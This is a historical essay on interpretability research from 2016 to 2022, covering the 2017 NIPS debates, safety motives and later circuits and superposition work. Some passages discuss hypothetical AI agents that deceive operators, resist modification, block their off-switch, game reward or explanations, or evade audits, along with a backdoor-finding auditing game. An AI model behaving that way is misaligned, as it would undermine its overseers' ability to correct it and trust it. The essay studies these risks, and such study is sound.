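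The advice to select a few causes is harder to apply safely. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite experiments in which people disproportionately preferred simpler explanations, even over more likely ones. They suggest that simpler explanations might be more useful when the main aim is to establish trust. Lipton's warning applies here, because an explanation that people accept more readily may be less accurate, making their trust misplaced. Research on what people find convincing can help with presenting a faithful explanation, but it can't establish whether the explanation is faithful in the first place.

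These authors all rejected the researcher's own intuition as a standard but proposed different replacements. Miller wanted to start from established theories of human explanation. Lipton wanted to ask the people affected and then choose a definition, and he considered that choice partly a question of values. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered one broad definition and hoped that experiments would reveal its components.

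They also differed on how much researchers had to test on people. Lipton thought researchers could show directly that a model has a particular form of transparency, but that post-hoc methods needed evidence that they achieved a stated goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted human evidence even for the claim that a class of simple models is interpretable. The long decision tree in their tutorial supports their view, since a person can in principle follow every step and still be unable to explain what the tree does.

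### The debate on 7 December

The NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning took place on 7 December 2017. Its five organizers included Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, according to the proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017). They had invited papers arguing both for and against interpretability, but the official NIPS description of the event already favored it. The description stated that straightforward black-box models would not suffice for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need to understand rare but serious mistakes.

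The programme included a moderated debate, which NeurIPS listed as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). The debaters discussed whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that it isn't, according to *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Lipton spoke on a separate panel that Caruana moderated.

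The post, based only on tweets about the debate, criticized LeCun for apparently describing drug trials as trying things and hoping that not too many people die. A commenter who had since learned what LeCun said corrected this. LeCun had explained that trials proceed in stages, starting with animals, and that researchers stop them if too many patients die or the drug is clearly succeeding. The commenter took his main point to be that testing is what matters in the end. He also said that doctors had used aspirin before 1970 without anyone knowing how it worked.

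According to the same reader, Caruana's main point was that some faults in the testing show up only when people can interpret the results. His example was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nautilus, a science magazine, explains that the hospital sent asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. The pattern was real in the hospital's records, but sending asthma patients home because of it would have been dangerous.

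Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of other pneumonia patients die, 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, and 20% of asthma patients would die without it. On records held back from training, a prediction of 5% for asthma patients would be correct, so a model that had learned the pattern would score better than one that hadn't. If the hospital then used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, asthma patients would lose the intensive care that had kept their death rate at 5%, and the rate would rise to 20%.

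The kind of trial LeCun described could have exposed the fault if it had measured what happened when the model influenced treatment. With these figures, sending 100 asthma patients home would cause 15 more deaths, although a well-run trial would stop before then. A doctor who could read the rule would catch the mistake without harming anyone. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for realistic trials than for tests on historical data, which are far more common in machine learning. The reader reported that LeCun conceded only that researchers have to test carefully.

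The case also has limits as an argument for interpretability. Doctors recognized the rule as wrong because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, and the same model may have learned other false rules that nobody would notice. The researchers also found the rule in a simple rule-based system and inferred that their neural networks must have learned it as well. In a February talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) warned that using black-box models in health care can be dangerous despite their high accuracy. This is a stronger argument for choosing a readable model than for adding saliency scores to an unreadable one. A doctor would need to know how the prediction responds to asthma alone, and Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP and Integrated Gradients unreliable for that kind of question.

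According to the blog post, the answer depends on how hard it is to gather data safely. A program that plays Go can generate practically unlimited games to test itself, but in medicine each new observation can harm people, so checking whether a prediction makes sense is more valuable. That seems right, and it is compatible with both positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, called the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining".

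In a later discussion of AI in medicine, which Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* summarizes, LeCun again said that testing and clinical trials were the answer more than explainability.

### The alchemy dispute

Another argument about rigor began at the same conference, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for work that had stood the test of time. In his talk, written with Benjamin Recht, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that researchers were getting practical results from methods they didn't understand.

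In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable but argued that inventions have almost always come before their theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that their training would converge, even though the networks often worked well. He told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining that others didn't.

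LeCun was mainly answering a demand for theorems, which Rahimi and Recht said they hadn't made. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that by rigor they meant better experiments more than mathematical theory. They wanted researchers to explain surprising results with controlled experiments, as physicists do, rather than just try things until a score improved. They wanted more effort to go into justifying methods, without any reduction in invention.

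They also corrected one of their own examples. In the talk, they had blamed the instability of gradient descent for a failure that began when someone changed how a program rounds numbers. A colleague found that the new rounding had changed a setting of the Adam optimizer, $\beta_2$, from 0.999 to 1. Adam divides one of its running averages, $v_t$, by a correction factor:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1 - \beta_2^t}$$

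At the first step ($t = 1$), the factor is 0.001 with the original setting but 0 with the new one, which makes the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a weakness of the algorithm. After another colleague questioned an extreme value in a different example, they reran it with $10^5$ instead of $10^{20}$, got similar behaviour and released the code so that readers could try it.

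One of their criticisms was that researchers keep adjusting a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and then credit gradient descent with special abilities. The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems criticized feature visualization for much the same kind of selection.

But the alchemy dispute was about whether researchers understand their methods for building networks, while the symposium debate was about whether someone needs to understand a particular trained model before relying on it. A hospital could have a complete theory of gradient descent and still not know that its pneumonia model had the asthma rule backwards, and a doctor could read that rule without knowing why the training procedure works. Rahimi and Recht treated the subjects as separate, describing work on interpretability as complementary to their own concern and equally important.

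People at the conference often linked the two disputes. One attendee, in *My NIPS write up*, reduced both to whether understanding matters or only the error on new data does. The disputes do overlap, because Lipton counted knowledge of the training procedure, which he called algorithmic transparency, as one form of interpretability. In both, LeCun accepted that a method can be useful before anyone can explain it. But he described a lack of theory as a problem that researchers should fix, whereas in the interpretability debate he denied that interpretability was necessary.

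### How researchers evaluated explanations

In May 2017, three months after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper appeared, Miller and colleagues examined the 23 articles on a reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one survey of cognitive science and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Three of those were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Of the other 14, four (29%) used data from experiments with people. Only one of the 17 based its algorithm on social-science research about explanation.

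The list was convenient rather than representative, but other people had compiled it, so Miller and his co-authors couldn't have picked articles to suit their argument. Even if the 14 articles had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 55%. They called the survey merely illustrative, and they didn't want every paper to include an experiment with people.

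The work on image classifiers from these years was similarly mixed. Doshi-Velez and Kim's categories fit it roughly as follows:

| Work | Evidence that the explanations made sense or were useful | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 2016 | 27 graduate students judged whether to trust a classifier | Human-grounded |
| Network Dissection, 2017 | Overlap with labelled pixels, and crowd workers' opinions of the labels | Functionally-grounded and human-grounded |
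| Integrated Gradients, 2017 | Axioms, and examples of faults found in networks | Mainly functionally-grounded |
| SHAP, 2017 | Axioms, and 30 people who divided up a score | Functionally-grounded and human-grounded |
| SmoothGrad, 2017 | The researchers' own view of the maps | None of the three |
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | The authors' own view of the images | None of the three |
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | 33 people predicted which photograph excited a channel more | Human-grounded |

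None of the human experiments in the table tested professionals doing their normal work with and without the explanations. Researchers also reversed the order that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended by adopting the axioms as standards before anyone had shown that scores that satisfy them help people with a task. The match between SHAP's scores and people's judgments of fair credit, for example, isn't evidence that the scores help a doctor.

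Experiments in which people performed tasks with a model became a more concrete alternative. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) cites both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim, and looks for definitions of interpretability that an experiment could prove wrong. Its tasks require people to understand a model's result for a particular input. If people can't do them, the model isn't interpretable in that sense, but success shows only that the model meets a minimum standard. For example, a defence lawyer who can reproduce a client's risk score may not be able to tell whether it is fair.

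## How safety entered interpretability work

To test whether an explanation serves its purpose, a researcher first has to say what the purpose is. In 2017 many researchers said it was safety, but they didn't all mean the same thing. Most of the concern recorded in documents from 2016 and 2017 is about hospitals, cars and loans. The documents also suggest that a few people began looking inside neural networks because they feared very capable AI, though some later accounts give the impression that this was the general motive.

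| Meaning of safety | Example of a failure | What someone would want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A hospital's model rates asthma patients as unlikely to die of pneumonia | Which facts about a patient the prediction depends on |
| Fair and explained decisions | A lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode | The reasons for that refusal |
| Long-term safety | An agent far more capable than any system of 2017 stops people from switching it off | What the agent represents and what it is trying to achieve |

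These meanings of safety overlap, since an advanced agent would also have to be reliable. But an explanation that helps with one kind of failure may not help with another. For example, attribution scores could show that a lender's model relied on a postcode. An agent that would block its off-switch, however, might behave normally until someone tried to switch it off, so there would be no suspicious decision to explain before then.

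### Transparency in the safety agendas of 2016 and 2017

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) proposed a research agenda for preventing accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, were its lead authors and contributed equally. The paper illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner, close its eyes so that it sees no mess, hide rubbish when nobody has time to check, put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or use factory cleaning fluids in an office.

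Transparency appears near the end, in a list of six related topics with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, not among the five problems. The entry consists of one question, how people can understand what complicated systems are doing, and citations to four works on visualization. Olah wrote one of the four and co-wrote another, the 2015 post *Inceptionism*. The authors considered all six topics urgent and promising, and expected some to overlap with the five problems.

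Olah was a leading researcher on visualization, but the safety agenda he helped write left it out almost entirely. This may be because the agenda concentrates on agents that act in the world, while most visualization work was about classifiers. Still, the omission counts against the idea that Olah and Amodei already saw visualization as central to safety.

One of the five problems Amodei and colleagues described has a close technical connection to feature visualization. They warned that if a neural network learns to score how well an agent is doing, the agent may find inputs that score extremely well for the wrong reasons. An agent searching for a high reward does much the same thing as a researcher using gradient ascent to excite a unit. If the network scores pictures of offices for cleanliness, the best-scoring picture may be noise.

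Ian Goodfellow, who ran the review of the Distill article, made a similar argument at a workshop on aligned AI in December 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's report on the conference, he said that an advanced agent could inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its own reward function. Making the agent uncertain about what people want wouldn't be enough, because an adversarial example can make it arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. Safety researchers would therefore worry about inputs like the patterns that Olah and his co-authors suppressed to get readable images.

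Interpretability had a clearer place in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). Richard Mallah wrote this survey for the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and last edited it on 2 January 2017. He treated transparency and interpretability as ways of monitoring an advanced agent, in a chapter on the long-term safety problem of keeping such agents under human control. He argued there that most goals would give a very capable agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it.

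Mallah described understanding and visualizing what neural networks learn as "a large need". He listed gradient heat maps and simple local approximations of a model, the idea behind LIME, among the available tools. He cautioned that monitoring would help only to a degree, and that once a system has to produce explanations, someone might find a way to game them. A system could also output a report with each action to help its operator evaluate it, but producing the most informative report might make the decisions less accurate. Monitoring takes up less than two of the survey's 41 pages before the references. Well before the Distill article appeared, long-term safety researchers had listed interpretability as one item among a great many.

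The best record of Amodei's view at the time is *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), an interviewer's rough summary of a talk that July, when he worked at OpenAI. Amodei named transparency and adversarial examples as areas where he wanted more research. The interviewer asked why this needed altruism, since companies also want systems that work as intended. Amodei replied that people tend to invest too little in transparency and safety research because, although it has short-term benefits, its long-term benefits are greater. He thought the work mattered more if very capable AI might arrive soon. He also wanted safety research to be useful as ordinary machine learning, because practical results would show researchers whether they were making progress.

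This is good evidence that Amodei already had a long-term reason for wanting transparency research before the Distill article came out. But he was describing work he hoped others would do, and their reasons may have been different. He said there were more promising directions than researchers, so what researchers explored depended heavily on what interested them.

### The workshop on safety-critical environments

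The day after the symposium debate on interpretability, the same conference, NeurIPS, hosted a workshop titled *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. Its abstract gives three areas of application: healthcare, autonomous systems, and complaints and liability in industries that rely on data. The title could easily mislead a later reader, because these areas concern reliability and accountability, and none is specifically about AI more capable than the systems of the day.

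The workshop's accepted papers, including *Beyond Sparsity*, had similar concerns. One project used reinforcement learning to work out treatments for sepsis, with the aim of producing policies that made sense to intensive care doctors. Another paper analysed which inputs matter to a classifier that can decline to answer, partly to help people keep their models small and easier to understand.

In the invited talk *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable*, Doshi-Velez (2017) planned to start with the difficulties of using AI in healthcare and then discuss how explanations could help hold its creators legally accountable. Suchi Saria, another invited speaker, who works on machine learning in medicine, was more doubtful, to judge by the title of her talk, *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* (2017). Amodei was also invited, but the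 conference's listing for his talk (Amodei, 2017) has no title or abstract. He may well have discussed long-term safety, given what he had said in July, but the listing doesn't show whether he did.

A second workshop, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, took up the question "now what?" and invited speakers from computer vision, language processing, neuroscience and medicine to discuss practical uses. It covered much of the same material as the first workshop, although only the first had "safety" in its title.

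### Krakovna's case for interpretability

The clearest argument of the time for connecting interpretability with long-term safety came from Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had been interested in both for some time. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) mentioned that she was working on a project about interpretability. She also described a symposium she had helped organize, where speakers disagreed about what interpretability was for. LeCun thought its main advantage was robustness, and that better methods of transferring learning between tasks should provide that anyway. Percy Liang thought researchers needed it to explain to the rest of the world what their systems were doing. Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended several priorities for advanced AI, and the ones she recorded included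 stable goals, interruptibility and containment, but not interpretability.

Two years later, Krakovna spoke at the interpretability symposium in Long Beach. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, she wrote that understanding a system can help people make sure its safe behaviour carries over to new situations and find the cause when it behaves unsafely.

Her main example was an agent that should be indifferent to whether people switch it off. Researchers would want to know whether the agent represents the off-switch internally and whether it uses that representation in its decisions. These questions can have different answers because a cleaning robot, for example, might have to recognise the switch just to avoid bumping into it.

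Krakovna's report doesn't tie this to a particular method, but a researcher could begin with TCAV, which Kim and her co-authors had just published. The researcher would use situations with and without the switch to find its direction in the agent's activations, then measure how sensitive the agent's score for blocking the switch is to that direction. With a gradient of $(1, 2)$ and a direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is 2.2, so a stronger representation of the switch makes the agent more inclined to block it. The sensitivity should be close to zero for an indifferent agent, but such a result wouldn't prove indifference, because the agent might represent the switch in a way that a linear classifier doesn't detect, or react only in situations that the researcher didn't include.

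Krakovna also wanted to find representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck". An agent that recognises these states could avoid causing damage or trapping itself while it explores. She noted that existing research mostly examined representations by visualizing them, but many concepts that matter for safety are hard to visualize. For example, a picture can show a cracked vase or a wet floor, but it can't easily show that only the vase is permanently damaged. This was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use the Distill method for long-term safety, and Krakovna raised it a month after the article appeared.

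Explanations of single decisions could also help researchers check whether a decision depended on something peculiar to the training environment, or on a sign that a dangerous state was close. Krakovna asked how an agent that could explain its actions in words would explain gaming its reward or going out of its way to disable the off-switch, but she didn't offer an answer. A fluent explanation might misrepresent how the agent made its decision, as a crisp saliency map can.

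Krakovna's last point was that safety could help interpretability researchers decide what to look for, at a time when people were still arguing about what "interpretability" meant and whether anyone needed it. She suggested that, from a safety perspective, it means whatever kind of understanding helps ensure that a system is safe. By this standard, a striking image of a unit is worth little if it doesn't help anyone predict how an agent will respond to its off-switch. Doshi-Velez and Kim had likewise asked researchers to name the use they had in mind, but in 2017 researchers could run experiments with radiologists and not yet with highly capable agents.

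Krakovna reasoned that people would care less about understanding systems that were fully robust and never made mistakes. That is true of an engineer worried about accidents. But a borrower who is refused a loan may be entitled to reasons even when the refusal was correct, and a scientist may want to know how a network works even if it never makes mistakes.

### Law, defence and curiosity

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, but the law did not apply until May 2018, so in 2017 companies and researchers were still working out what it would require. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, at Oxford, argued that it would effectively create a "right to explanation". The organizers of the workshop on safety-critical environments also thought it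 gave citizens this right.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, argued that the law contained no such right. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble that guides interpretation. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three took to mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, and that this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scoring, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough.

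The two readings call for different methods. Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of income, deducts two for every €1,000 of debt and requires 20 points. A general description would give that rule. An applicant with €40,000 of income and €12,000 of debt gets 16 points, and an explanation of the refusal would add that €10,000 of debt would have been low enough. For a neural network, a general description might reveal little beyond the list of inputs, so explaining one refusal would require something like attribution scores or a search for changes that would reverse it.

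The United States government funded interpretability research for a different reason, mainly a concern with reliability. DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016, and the programme's teams started work in 2017. DARPA wanted models that could explain themselves while remaining accurate, so that analysts and the operators of autonomous systems would know when to trust them. The explanations also had to be faithful, since a good explanation should sometimes make the user trust the system less.

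Other people wanted explanations to help the technology gain acceptance. The organizers of AAAS's *Beyond the Black Box*, a session at a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2017, warned that opaque systems could be slow to spread in medicine, public services and finance if the public insisted on understanding them. Someone with only this aim could settle for an explanation that was persuasive but wrong. Debugging gives researchers more reason to find a correct explanation, because a wrong one won't lead them to the fault. One example is the flaw that Sundararajan and his co-authors traced in their network for molecules.

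Curiosity is the most visible motive in Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization*, which opens with the question, "Have you ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks?" The article itself opens with a "growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans", but doesn't specify who felt this or why. It thanks Amodei but makes no argument about safety. Neither the acknowledgement nor the missing argument is strong evidence about whether safety motivated the work. Amodei had worked at the same company as Olah and written a paper with him, so he may have helped in ways unrelated to safety, and researchers often leave their personal reasons out of technical articles.

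### Olah's and Amodei's reasons, as they gave them later

By March 2018 Olah and his collaborators were making a safety argument in print. Olah and Satyanarayan presented *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mainly as a way to connect neurons to what a network does, but it also discusses training models to pursue goals that are hard to specify. People can give feedback on a model's behaviour, but a problem may not show up in the behaviour they see during training. If they could also give feedback on how the model reached its decisions, they might train it to make the right decisions for the right reasons. Olah and his collaborators warned that this could instead produce a model that only looked right in their interface.

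Suppose a trainer penalizes a network whenever the gradient highlights the snow behind a husky. The network might learn to rely less on the snow, or it might learn to respond to snow so strongly that its output saturates, meaning it levels off. The gradient would then be zero even though removing the snow would still change the answer. The saliency map would look better, but the network would depend on snow as much as before.

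The fullest early account of Olah's reasons comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who posts as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah, but cautioned that it was his own interpretation. He listed four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

- Auditing: people examine a system before they release it, and start again if it has learned something dangerous.
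- Deliberate design: researchers build systems from an understanding of why they work, instead of trying many designs and keeping whatever scores best.
- Feedback on process: people train a model on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
- Microscopes: people train a model to make predictions, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of building an agent to act for them.

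Olah's team at OpenAI was using a game to measure its progress on auditing. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Like the controlled tests of saliency methods, the game has a known right answer. Hubinger added that auditing should help as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools, which excludes one of the cases that most worry people concerned with long-term safety.

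Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", meaning his views in November 2019, two years after the Distill article. Hubinger noted that hardly any of this thinking had been written down before, and Olah gave much of the credit to other people around Distill. When a reader described him as optimistic about understanding neural networks, Olah agreed but said he was probably motivated more by aesthetics. He had been obsessed with what goes on inside the networks for almost seven years and found the partial answers beautiful.

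Both motives appear again in the 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The host, Rob Wiblin, began by suggesting that Olah had spent the past eight years helping to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to do what people intend. Olah replied that he didn't have a very confident view of what the safety problem was. He worried about using systems in high-stakes situations without knowing how they worked, because tests cover only the problems that someone has thought of. A system might also behave correctly for the wrong reasons, for example to obtain a reward rather than to help. But he talked just as eagerly about curiosity, saying that if an alien organism could do what neural networks do, biologists would fight for the right to study it.

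Wiblin's opening remark shows how easily hindsight can make a career look more deliberate than it was. Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, could give a similar impression of the field. He begins with the danger that AI systems might deceive people or seek power, and says that for these and other reasons, understanding them seems overwhelmingly important. He then turns to the field's history, starting with the vision models of 2014 to 2020. Although the early researchers' papers from 2017 don't mention deception, this order suggests that they were trying to prevent it. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account. He also runs Anthropic, which hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The essay is good evidence of why he made interpretability central to Anthropic when he helped found the company, but much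 weaker evidence of why anyone visualized units in 2017.

### Doubts among safety researchers

In 2017 safety researchers mostly doubted particular techniques. Krakovna questioned visualization, and Mallah expected people or systems to game explanations. The recorded objections to the larger hope that people could fully understand a powerful system date from 2019 or later and come mainly from the discussion of Hubinger's post.

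Olah believed that with enough effort, researchers could translate a neural network into code that people could read, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked how such code could be faithful to a network that works with continuous quantities. He also thought that training a model through feedback on its reasoning sounded like a very inefficient way to program. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered the question about faithfulness by proposing a test, which was that the code should be able to replace the original network without any loss of accuracy. None of the saliency methods of 2017 attempted to meet this demanding standard.

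Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, doubted that the approach would work on powerful systems. One of his reasons was that feature visualization produces noise without constraints, which suggested to him that researchers didn't understand what the neurons represented. He also said that Go players had learned a good deal from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. Ben Pace reported that Jessica Taylor, who had commented on Mallah's survey, had tried to understand machine-learning systems and had made little progress. Olah replied to such doubts that many people in 2013 had thought it impossible to understand vision models, and that researchers had since made a lot of progress.

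### Who had which motive

Judging by documents from 2017, the main safety motives in the field as a whole were reliability and accountability. The workshop organizers, Doshi-Velez, and DARPA all wrote about systems already in use or soon to be. Krakovna was plainly motivated by long-term safety, which was also one of Amodei's reasons for wanting more transparency research. Mallah's survey shows that other safety researchers knew about the idea, although few of them were developing the methods.

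Interpretability research also influenced work on safety. In October 2018, a reading group at the University of Cambridge asked how to design AI that reliably follows its users' true intentions as it becomes more capable. The group chose Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on rigor as that week's reading, though Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the word "safety" for such things as a self-driving car in city traffic.

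Olah's motives are the hardest to judge. He helped write a safety agenda in 2016, so he had certainly thought about AI accidents before he worked on the Distill article, and this probably had some influence on his choice of research. But the agenda included only one line on visualization, the article contained no safety argument, and when he discussed his motives in 2019 he put aesthetics ahead of optimism. The evidence best supports curiosity as his motive, though safety probably became a more explicit part of his reasoning between 2016 and 2018.

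## What later mechanistic interpretability kept and changed

In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked whether people could reverse-engineer a neural network, and noted that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to. Reverse-engineering a network means working out from its weights the steps that turn an input into an answer. Researchers now call this mechanistic interpretability. It began with GoogLeNet, optimized images, attribution scores and the unsolved problem of mixed units, all carried over from the research of 2017. By 2023 much of it concerned language models, which have far more units to explain.

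### Attribution between hidden layers

Four months after the Distill article, Olah and Satyanarayan combined its images with attribution. They thought pixels were poor things to score, because a pixel means little apart from its neighbours and changes with brightness even when what the picture shows stays the same. For the label "Labrador retriever", they asked whether the floppy ear that the network had detected at a position mattered, rather than whether the colour of a pixel there did. They labelled each unit with its optimized image, so readers saw a drawing of an ear instead of a channel number.

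Each unit's score was its activation multiplied by the gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and a small increase in it raises the Labrador score at a rate of 0.5 per unit, the channel's attribution score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is gradient times input with a hidden unit in place of a pixel, so it has the same problem with saturation. The same formula works between two hidden layers, which let readers pick a detector and see which earlier channels contributed to it.

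Olah and Satyanarayan cited the constant-shift paper's criticism of saliency methods. They replied that the relation between adjacent layers is almost linear, and that these scores are exact for a linear function. That is a good answer for adjacent layers, but for layers further apart they had only their experience that scores for high-level features were more consistent than scores for pixels. They also altered the gradient to remove the checkerboard noise that pooling creates, which would otherwise have dominated their diagrams. They didn't test whether this made the diagrams more accurate.

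The other difficulty was the number of activations, since one of GoogLeNet's middle layers produces over 100,000 for a single photograph. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" arranged these in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximated the table with a few groups of channels that tend to be active together. With six groups, the approximation needs only 4,248 numbers, but the groups have to be recomputed for each photograph. The paper also mentioned early work on directions that would be meaningful for every image, which sparse autoencoders later tried to find.

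### Circuits and the car detector

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to interpret a network's weights, which are the same for every input, because attribution explains the network's response to only one input. They proposed that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in activation space, and that weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand. They also suspected that different networks form the same features and circuits, but called their evidence for this anecdotal.

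Their best evidence concerned curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Optimized images were only one of seven arguments that these units detected curves. The photographs that activated the units contained curves at the expected angle, and drawings of such curves made for the test also activated them. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell as that of the detector for the next angle rose. The weights feeding each detector were positive along the shape of a curve, and the units that used its output detected things such as circles and spirals. Finally, if the researchers understood the circuit, they should be able to write its weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports doing so, and the handmade units approximated the real ones across a range of angles and sizes. This is much stronger evidence than the Distill article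 had for any unit, although it covers only one family of simple detectors.

The car detector is in a later layer, mixed4c. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to contain another car detector, but the car unit's output went to several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Because cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer could still distinguish them. Superposition would also explain units like the one for cats and cars. They stated flatly that this unit wasn't responding to anything cats and cars have in common.

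Olah and colleagues expected readers to ask how to judge such claims, and described two existing proposals. One was a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods. The other was experiments with users, close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted. They suggested a third model, natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a particular network. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit a weight. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a young science that hasn't settled what to study or how, and pointed out that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were also qualitative.

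They had a point about usefulness, since a description of a circuit can be true without helping a doctor. The comparison with Hooke is weaker because it shows that a qualitative discovery can matter, but not that a particular one is correct. They themselves recalled that an early cell theorist was "horribly wrong" about how cells form.

The car detector was eventually tested in the way they had asked for. If the network stores "car" among dog units for later use, some later unit should have weights that recover it from them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later unit does. He called the original interpretation an error and the circuit ordinary generalization. It was the only example of such storage that he and his co-authors had published, and he had never seen another. By then the idea that networks store features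 this way had guided a large part of the field for six years.

### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) added to the evidence from the car circuit. They built a small network whose features they knew in advance, and found that it stored more features than it had units.

Their network squeezes a list of feature strengths, $x$, into a shorter list, $h$, and then tries to recover the original:

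$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

With three features and two units, the network can point the features in three directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for A, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for B and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for C. With $b$ at zero, what comes out depends on how many features are present:

| Features present | Before ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
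| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the spurious negative values for the other two. Two features that occur together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, two or more occur together in about 1% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%.

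Both units in this example mix features. The first responds to all three, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. A visualization of either unit would show unrelated things, even though the network handles each feature separately.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and let training determine how the features were arranged. With 20 features and five units, a network trained on features that were nearly always present stored the five most important and ignored the others. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated shapes. A version without ReLU never stored more than five. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but the researchers chose features that were independent and often absent, and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

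Units that respond to several unrelated features don't prove superposition, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, which mixed all its units without adding any directions. A network could mix its units in the same way without storing more features than it has units.

### Sparse autoencoders

In 2017 Olah and his co-authors could draw any direction in a layer but had almost no idea how to pick meaningful ones. A sparse autoencoder picks them automatically. It is a second, smaller network, and training it takes these steps:

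1. Run a great deal of text through the language model and record the activations $h$ at one layer.
2. Turn each $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $f$, none of them negative.
3. Rebuild $h$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each feature, multiplied by its strength.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the error plus a penalty on the total strength:

$$L = \Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

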